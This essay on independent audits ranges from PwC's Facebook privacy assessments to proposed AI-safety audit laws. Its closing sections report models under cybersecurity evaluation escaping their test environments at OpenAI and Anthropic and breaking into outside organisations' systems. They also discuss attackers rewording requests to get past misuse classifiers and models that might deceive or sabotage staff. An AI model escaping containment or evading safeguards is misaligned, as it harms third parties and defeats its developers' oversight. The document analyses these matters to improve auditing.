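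### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about who could see their data. Users could restrict a post to friends, but if a friend installed an app, its developer could collect the post too. The settlement order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it, first after six months and then every two years.

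The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) quotes the order, which required the assessor to list Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and how they met the order's requirements, and certify that they had given "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy throughout the period assessed.

FTC officials described these assessments as audits. One predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018). The Daily Herald reported that Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

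PwC gave a favourable opinion on Facebook's privacy programme three times, for periods ending in February 2013, 2015 and 2017. The FTC released redacted copies to the privacy group EPIC in 2018. In the last one, *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), PwC assessed "Management's Assertion" that the programme was effective against "Company-specific criteria". Facebook had therefore written both the claim and the criteria. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

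PwC concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance to protect the privacy" of users' information, in all material respects, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The opinion covered two whole years, more than auditors of financial controls claim to cover.

PwC's assessment of Facebook did not cover the whole company. FTC staff wrote to Facebook in 2015 and again in 2017 to ask how PwC had dealt with the businesses Facebook had bought. PwC replied in 2015 that it had left out affiliates that still ran independently, although it tested Facebook's own controls where those affiliates used them.

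### Cambridge Analytica and the rules for developers

The SEC (2019) alleged in a complaint that by December 2015, ten months into PwC's last period, Facebook knew a researcher had improperly sold information on tens of millions of its users to the data analytics firm Cambridge Analytica. The estimate later rose to 87 million users, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, which dates the data collection to 2014–2016. PwC's second and third opinions together cover those years. When the scandal broke in 2018, outsiders did not know whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* (2018).

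Reasonable assurance leaves room for failures, so one misuse of data, even a huge one, does not prove that an opinion was wrong. The Justice Department's complaint casts more doubt on PwC's conclusion, because it alleges that an entire group of controls did not work as Facebook had described them.

Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access to users' data. It had them agree to its rules and relied on punishing those who broke them. According to the complaint, how severely and quickly Facebook punished a developer depended partly on how much money the developer brought in. In 2013, Facebook considered letting apps that spent at least $250,000 on mobile advertising explain why they needed the data, and cutting off those that spent less. Facebook did not tell PwC that it treated developers differently.

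The complaint also describes an automated tool that checked whether each app had a working link to a privacy policy. Facebook did not read the policies to see whether they complied with its rules. An auditor who repeated the tool's check on 60 apps could have found no deviations, and would have learned almost nothing about what happened to users' data.

Facebook also told users in April 2014 that it would stop developers from collecting data about an app user's friends. It then privately let more than two dozen developers continue after the April 2015 cut-off, some until June 2018.

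Facebook settled the case in 2019 for $5 billion, so no court tested these allegations, and the government did not sue PwC. If the allegations are true, PwC failed at discovery, the first factor in DeAngelo's formula. It might have discovered the favouritism by sampling developers who had broken the rules and comparing their punishments with their advertising budgets. But it would first have had to suspect that the two were related, and a list of controls written by Facebook would have given it no reason to.

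### Gray's criticism of the assessments

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, published her criticism in April 2018, a few weeks after the scandal broke. She argued that such assessments rest on "management assertions" and can become circular, because managers assert that they have a reasonable privacy programme and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify that they do. She quoted a security expert who compared such a company to a high jumper who designs the bar and decides how high to set it.

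Her examples are mostly from Google, which was under a similar order. Google's assessor evaluated seven points, including that Google had a written privacy programme, had employees working on it, and monitored its effectiveness. The assessor reported testing every control by some combination of inquiry, observation, inspection and examination. Gray points out that, for any given control, this might mean only that someone had asked an employee whether it existed.

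The circularity charge is partly unfair, because an auditor of financial controls also starts from a claim by management, and PwC did test Facebook's controls. Gray herself accepts that a detailed enough attestation would look much like an audit. The weakness is mainly in the criteria. For financial controls, the SEC requires a recognised framework, and the auditor can ask whether a material error in the accounts could get past the controls. Facebook's order required "sufficient effectiveness" but did not specify how many users would have to be affected by a data leak for the controls to be judged insufficient.

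The AICPA, the US accountants' institute, had published better criteria, a set of detailed privacy principles with examples of controls. According to Gray, Google and Facebook instead used customised checklists that bore no resemblance to these principles. The orders allowed this because they required only procedures and standards that the profession generally accepts. She also found no sign in the public versions of the reports that anyone had mapped where users' data went, which is the privacy equivalent of making a complete list of payments. Those versions were heavily redacted, so the full reports may have been better.

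Events after PwC's first assessment support her argument about criteria. In its 2013 report, PwC said it had found little evidence that Facebook monitored whether device makers respected privacy settings in the apps they built. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook responded to this finding by changing the standard for later assessments.

Gray describes a similar problem with a review of Uber's privacy practices. The reviewers read policies and interviewed staff, and concluded that Uber had a data security programme "reasonably designed" to protect customers, but stated that a technical audit of the security controls was outside their scope. Their conclusion is at best an opinion on design effectiveness, but a customer could easily take it as assurance that the controls worked.

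A weak assessment can protect the company. In a 2015 case against the identity-protection firm LifeLock, one FTC commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

### The 2019 order

The FTC rewrote the rules for Facebook's assessor in the 2019 settlement. The table compares the two orders, using the FTC's (2019) summary.

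| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | Facebook | A board committee without managers, with FTC approval |
| Who can remove the assessor | Not specified in the summary | Only that committee and the FTC |
| Evidence | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | The assessor may not rely solely on what management says |
| Information | No specific duty to report incidents to the assessor | Facebook must hand over all relevant privacy information and report incidents |
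| Contact with the board | None required | Quarterly meetings without management |

The consultancy Protiviti became the new assessor. In its first report, from July 2021, Protiviti said it had not relied primarily on management's assertions and listed "gaps and weaknesses" in the programme. It called the programme logical and appropriately comprehensive but said that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

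Protiviti's verdict was very different from PwC's three favourable ones. The new rules are a plausible reason, but Protiviti was also a different firm, and it was looking at a newer and more demanding programme only about a year after the order took effect. This case had no random assignment, as Gujarat did, to separate the effect of the rules from everything else that had changed.

In 2023 FTC staff relied on the assessor's findings when the agency accused Meta (formerly Facebook) of breaking the new order. The staff wrote that the gaps and weaknesses presented "substantial risks to the public", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023). Meta called the case baseless and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Outsiders cannot judge who was right, because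 the public versions of the documents don't show what the gaps were. A Meta spokesman told MLex that the FTC had decided on the redactions in the assessor's report with input from Meta and the assessor.

### SOC 2 reports and the companies that buy them

Gray thinks the Google and Facebook assessments were probably SOC 2 reports, which many software companies buy without an order from a regulator. A customer about to give a supplier its payroll data, for example, can read the supplier's report instead of sending its own auditor.

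The AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The supplier decides which of the others to include, which of its systems the report covers, and which controls it will rely on to meet the criteria. SOC 2 is better than Facebook's arrangement because the supplier does not write the criteria, but the criteria are general. For example, they require the supplier to restrict access to its systems, but a supplier that reviews its list of users every day and one that does so once a quarter can both receive a clean opinion.

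A careful customer can check what an audit covered by reading the report's description of the system, the controls and the auditor's test results. If the supplier left the database holding the customer's payroll data out of scope, a clean opinion is of little use to that customer, who can at least notice the omission by reading the report.

Many customers probably don't read that far. If a purchasing department only checks that a supplier has a report, the supplier gains nothing by hiring a more thorough auditor, who would charge more, take longer and perhaps find problems. Auditors then compete on price and speed, much as the rating agencies competed on leniency before 2008. Suppliers increasingly use compliance software that collects evidence automatically and provides ready-made policies. This software can improve an audit by checking a setting on every laptop instead of a sample of 25.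 But if the auditor gets most of its clients through the software company, it has a reason not to question the evidence.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells such software, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the accusations as unproven, but warns that if they are true, the companies that relied on the certifications may be liable. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Several customers announced that they were moving to competitors, though they would have had reason to do so whether or not the accusations were true.

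Templates could well explain why two reports describe controls in the same words, but they would be a poor explanation for identical test results. A customer who has only its own supplier's report cannot compare it with others, and suppliers usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Under article 37, the auditor checks whether the platform complied with its obligations under the Act and with any codes of conduct it has signed up to. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot choose one that has sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months or has audited it for more than ten years in a row. The fee cannot depend on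 the result.

The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance. The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation:

- positive: the platform complied
- positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements
- negative: the platform did not comply

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, just as a single material weakness makes an opinion on financial controls adverse. A platform that breached one minor duty could therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that breached ten important ones, so readers need the individual conclusions to distinguish them.

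Article 37 is more flexible than the PCAOB's rules when the auditor lacks evidence. An auditor who cannot audit one element, or cannot reach an opinion on it, must explain why in the report, but can still reach conclusions on the rest. This should make it easier for auditors to admit that they could not test something, since the platform does not lose the whole opinion.

Some of the obligations suit ordinary audit methods. For example, a platform that removes a post generally has to give the user a statement of reasons, so an auditor can draw 60 removals at random and look for the statements. Other obligations are much harder to test, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, including harm to elections or to children. An auditor cannot tell from a list of removals whether a recommendation algorithm has damaged public debate, and two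 competent auditors could disagree about which measures are reasonable. The platform has to give its auditor any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If the auditor adopts these because nothing better is available, the platform is again partly setting the standard it is judged against.

The Act limits the damage in two ways. Within a month of receiving an audit report that is not positive, the platform must explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report, and the first reports came out in late 2024. The Commission can also investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whatever the auditor concluded.

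### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, has much simpler criteria. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

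impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software passes 20% of men and 10% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5. Different auditors with the same data should get the same number, so this criterion is far easier to measure than "reasonable" privacy protection. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

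For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the notices that the law requires for applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer decides in the first instance whether its software does. An outsider cannot tell an employer that believes its software is outside the law from one that ignores the law, because neither publishes anything.

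The published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general, because an employer whose audit comes out badly has a strong reason to stop using the software, or to decide that the law did not apply to it, before publishing the result.

The city has done little to find out which employers break the law. Its consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, according to an audit of the city's enforcement published in December 2025. The department had relied largely on complaints, and received only two in the law's first two years. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

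## Laws and commitments that call for audits of AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety controls, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That September six technology companies promised the White House that they would use external auditors. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require audits nationwide.

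Most of these audits concern a developer's safety framework, the rules it publishes for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. The Illinois law and the federal bill define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

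### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test every new model with 200 questions about making biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that answers more than 80% correctly. An auditor who checks compliance examines whether staff gave every model the test, recorded the scores correctly and added the safeguards when the framework required them. A developer could pass this audit every year even if its threshold were far too high. An auditor who judges adequacy also asks whether the questions are hard enough, whether a model that scores 75% is already dangerous, and whether the safeguards work.

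Auditors of financial controls have to consider whether a control is adequate, because they judge its design by whether it keeps material errors out of the accounts, an aim the company did not choose. The $10,000 limit on the wholesaler's payment review was therefore a deficiency, even though the manager followed it exactly.

Compliance with a developer's published framework is easier to audit. Two auditors who read the same test records should usually agree on whether staff ran the tests, and outsiders can read the framework and judge whether it is strict enough. But a developer that expects a compliance audit has a reason to promise less, since a vague or undemanding framework is easier to follow.

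The table compares the main instruments as of December 2026. None of them states whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance.

| | White House accord | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Law; audits start in 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary |
| What the outsider examines | Controls, monitoring and detection | Compliance with the law's framework and reporting duties; internal controls | Compliance with the developer's framework; internal controls | Adequacy of the framework, governance and safeguards | The model |
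| Criteria | Companies still to set them | The law and the developer's own framework | The developer's framework, subject to federal minimums | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The code's rules for model evaluations |
| Who does the work | Independent external auditor | Competent third party | Competent third party | Verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Qualified independent evaluators |
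| Access | Not specified | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems | Adequate access to the model |
| Who reads the report | Board committee | Public and state officials, with redactions | Public, with redactions; federal officials | Commerce Department in full; public with redactions | EU AI Office |
| Who supervises the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department | Nobody |

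### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and fits on one page. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists the four layers that the companies agreed to adopt:

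1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor that assesses whether they work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports

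The accord's four layers are much the same as a listed company's financial controls, internal auditors, external auditor and audit committee. But a listed company also has a legal duty to publish the auditor's opinion, a recognised framework to measure its controls against, and a regulator that inspects the auditor, none of which the accord's layers include.

The internal team would also repair controls and check them, two jobs that auditors try to keep separate. When the team checks its own repairs, the external auditor should give its findings less weight.

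According to Crowell & Moring, the companies will "meet regularly to establish standards". This improves on Facebook's privacy assessments because no single company can tailor the criteria to itself. But the audited companies would set the standards together, without the public comment that the SEC expects for a financial control framework. Crowell & Moring also warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to pace development.

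On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January.

On this schedule, the auditors could arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. They could spend that month learning how the company works, as a new financial auditor would. But an accountant who follows professional standards needs suitable criteria before agreeing to give assurance.

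The White House also said the internal team and the auditor were there to "monitor model safety". An auditor who monitored models day to day would be running a control and so could not give an independent opinion on it. The phrase may just be loose wording in a press statement.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still fair, because under the accord nobody would notice if an auditor signed off on controls without testing them.

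### Illinois and "substantial" compliance

The Illinois Senate passed the Act, also known as SB 315, by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York also have laws on the most capable AI models, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

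The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, which the Act does not set.

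Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes these audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", which could suggest that the auditor decides whether the models are safe. The Act doesn't require that. The auditor must report:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
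- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit

The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". Suppose the developer in the earlier example released 12 models in a year and skipped the biological weapons test for one of them. An auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance if that model was a minor update, but not if it was the most capable model the company had ever built, even though the developer ran 92% of the tests in both cases. Financial auditors can judge a deficiency against the size of error that would matter to investors. An AI auditor could ask whether a deviation left a reasonable possibility of a catastrophe, but the Act does not require this.

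A material deviation also differs from a material weakness because it has already happened. If a single overworked employee runs every test correctly all year, the developer has no deviation to report, even though the testing might stop if she resigned. The auditor should find this weakness when assessing internal controls. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to conclude whether the controls were effective, so a serious weakness need not lead to anything like an adverse opinion.

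### Which auditing standards apply?

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". US accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the AICPA's rules on auditing financial statements, which help little in checking whether a developer tested a model properly. The AICPA's attestation standards would fit better, since they cover subjects other than accounts. The Act does not specify which standards apply, and the auditor need not be an accountant.

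The choice would affect what readers get. An accountant who applied the attestation standards could not offer a limited assurance review of the internal controls. A technical firm might instead rely on "best practices", which are far from settled for AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best current outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can compare audits, but the Illinois law has no such scale.

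The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An accounting firm could therefore probably qualify by hiring such experts.

### Access, independence and penalties in Illinois

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions are understandable, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. But an auditor who cannot keep copies will have little evidence on file. If somebody later questions the audit, it will be hard to establish whether the evidence supported the report.

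Employees may know about problems that don't appear in the documents. Developers must give staff who work on safety incidents an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. An auditor who asked to read those reports would have a good chance of finding skipped tests, and could argue that the reports are reasonably necessary for the audit.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The SEC bans financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit, but the Act has no such ban and does not require auditor rotation. A consultancy that helped write a framework might therefore be able to audit compliance with it, unless a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

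Illinois is stricter about disclosing conflicts of interest than the PCAOB, whose rules require the auditor to disclose them only to the audit committee. In Illinois the developer must publish the audit report, including the list of conflicts, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but a conflict of interest would rarely qualify as either. State officials, like the public, receive only a redacted copy.

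If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The larger penalty is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who writes a misleading report, and it gives the public no right to sue. An Illinois auditor who keeps quiet about a problem therefore faces less legal risk than one who audits a listed company.

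### Compliance audits under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They sort developers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

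| Size of developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and a licensed verifier |

Both groups must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois counts revenue but not spending, so a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million would need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois.

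The rules for the compliance audit closely follow the Illinois text, including the phrase "substantially complied" and the ban on financial interests. But the framework would have to meet minimum requirements written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If those requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer make its audit easy by promising very little. The auditor could also question staff and examine systems.

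It is unclear how much of the audit report the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted version, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

### Licensed verifiers and the question of adequacy

A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Its review would cover risks from models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

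The test for adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion (these figures are also invented). If the safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 2%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails.

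Experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 5%, and no sample of past tests would settle the question. The test also allows more risk for more useful models. If the benefits rose to $40 billion, the model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass.

Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Unlike Facebook, which wrote the criteria for PwC, the developer would therefore not write its own. However, two verifiers with different approved methods could reach different conclusions about the same company.

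At least every six months, verifiers would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. They would have to describe any limits on their access and certify that they had left out nothing material. The developer would then explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether the plan was good enough.

A verifier would also have to report within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend the model. Investors, by contrast, normally wait a year for the next opinion on a company's financial controls.

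The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems and to report them, which are the two factors in DeAngelo's formula.

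But the bill would also remove most of the threat of lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims or their families could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction would then be the loss of the verifier's licence. A regulator with only two or three verifiers to choose from might hesitate to revoke a licence, just as regulators hesitate to shut down a large accounting firm.

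### Prospects for the bill

House leaders referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November's elections. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which she would have to reintroduce the bill.

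The rewrite of the federal bill could decide whether Illinois can keep its audit requirement. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the laws it targets. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict. Illinois has also prepared for a federal law by allowing its officials to let a developer comply with federal rules instead, provided those rules require audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

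### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, generally requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves.

A signatory can do without the outside evaluators if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. It can also do without them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers poor terms may also get no suitable applicants.

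These evaluators examine the model rather than the company's controls. They might find that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but they would not learn whether staff had followed the safety framework all year. The developer itself has to review the framework regularly, and the code treats whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it as separate questions. An outside auditor does not have to answer either question, though the EU's AI Office can challenge the developer's answers.

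### Who may act as an auditor

California's 2025 law on the most capable models, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a first step and say California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". In October 2026 the state enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation could keep out incompetent firms, but it would not stop a competent firm from being lenient with a paying client.

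Virginia's recent law SB 384 only directs state officials to study whether licensed verifiers would be feasible and what effect they would have, according to DLA Piper (2026). A New York bill in the State Senate's records would define a "third party verifier" as someone, other than an affiliate, whom a large developer engages to verify compliance with the developer's own framework. Like the Illinois auditor, this verifier would check whether the developer followed its framework but would not assess whether the framework was adequate.

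## Which AI safety controls an auditor can test

Some of the controls that an auditor hired under the Illinois law will examine resemble the wholesaler's invoice matching, and others have no counterpart in accounting. A developer might require two managers to approve every model release, run software that blocks questions about nerve agents, and state that its model does not deceive the company's staff. The auditor can sample the approvals. She can test the software only against the questions she thinks to ask, and experts have not agreed on any test for whether the model deceives staff.

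### Records, safeguards and dispositions

| What the control depends on | Examples | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and approvals | Access rights, release sign-offs, incident reports | How often staff followed the procedure | Whether the people who signed judged well |
| Technical safeguards | Misuse classifiers, isolated test environments | Whether they stop the attacks the auditor tries | Attacks that nobody tried |
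| The model's dispositions | "The model does not sabotage its developer's work" | Whether it misbehaved in the tests | How it behaves elsewhere |

Ordinary audit methods work well for access rights. Suppose a developer grants staff access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) 800 times a year. The auditor can draw 59 of those grants at random and check that each has a recorded approval. Since the records are electronic, she can also compare every account with the list of current employees.

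Incident reports are harder to test, because the auditor has to search system logs or talk to staff to find incidents that nobody reported. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks conversations matter most. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports his view that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

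A misuse classifier is a program that reads users' requests or the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. Although it is automated, a single test is not enough, because a request it blocks may get through in different words. If the classifier blocks 299 harmful requests out of 299, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests drawn in the same way. But attackers reword a request until it works, rather than drawing requests at random. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 500 versions would have a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

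According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor with only a few weeks and outside access to a model can find basic failures in its safeguards, but not dangerous abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out.

An accountant could not begin testing a model's dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive, because there are no suitable criteria for what counts as deception or which situations the tests must cover.

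### Auditing the isolation of a model under test

Developers measure how well a model can hack by telling it to break into practice targets. They therefore need a control to ensure that models under evaluation cannot reach outside systems. An auditor could take this control through the same steps as a financial one:

1. objective: no model under evaluation connects to a computer outside its test environment, where it might attack a real company
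2. population: every run that the control should cover, including runs in environments that outside partners operate, and training runs on the same infrastructure
3. design test: an engineer walks the auditor through an environment and shows her each connection and what blocks it
4. operating test: the auditor tries to open an outside address from inside each environment, and checks the network records of past runs
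5. deviation: any connection to a system that is not on the approved list, even a harmless one
6. severity: whether the failure leaves a reasonable possibility of serious harm, after allowing for compensating controls such as live monitoring

Sampling past runs is the weakest part of this plan. If the control fails once in 100,000 runs, a random sample of 60 runs has a 0.06% chance of including a failure. The auditor would need to sample about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

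Even an auditor who chooses the riskiest runs may be unlikely to find a failure. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the July incident came from the 22% of tasks that none of its models had ever solved. If failures were equally concentrated in those tasks, an auditor who drew all 60 runs from them would have about a 0.25% chance of finding one.

The auditor has better options than sampling. Computers record evaluation runs in full, so software can search all of them for outside connections. The auditor can also try to break out of the evaluation environment, which directly tests the barrier that applies to every run there.

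### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

This control failed at both companies in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company believed | Its test environment, which it had tested and validated, kept models off the internet | Its evaluation partner's environments had no internet connection |
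| Earliest known failure | 26 May | April |
| What exposed the breaches | A security alert on 19 July | A review of old runs that began on 23 July |
| Whose systems the models entered | Hugging Face, a customer's application on another platform, and OpenAI's own network | Three outside organisations |
| Would checking configurations have found it sooner? | Probably not | Very probably |

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, with three models involved across the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. A random sample of 60 runs would have had a 0.26% chance of including at least one of the six, and an auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

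But those odds apply to finding a break-in. The control failed as soon as the connection was open, whether or not a model used it. An auditor who tried to load an outside web page from the affected environments would probably have found the fault within minutes. Anthropic says that checking all internet access paths beforehand would have helped.

Neither Anthropic nor its partner company, Irregular, knew about the open connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. The wholesaler and its logistics company have the same problem, because each can assume that the other is running the control. If Anthropic had stated in writing that the environments were sealed, it would have made a false statement in good faith.

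OpenAI's case is harder because its models got past the barrier by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. An auditor who compared the settings with the approved design would have found that they matched. A skilled team attacking the environment might have discovered the flaws, but OpenAI had already tested it without finding them.

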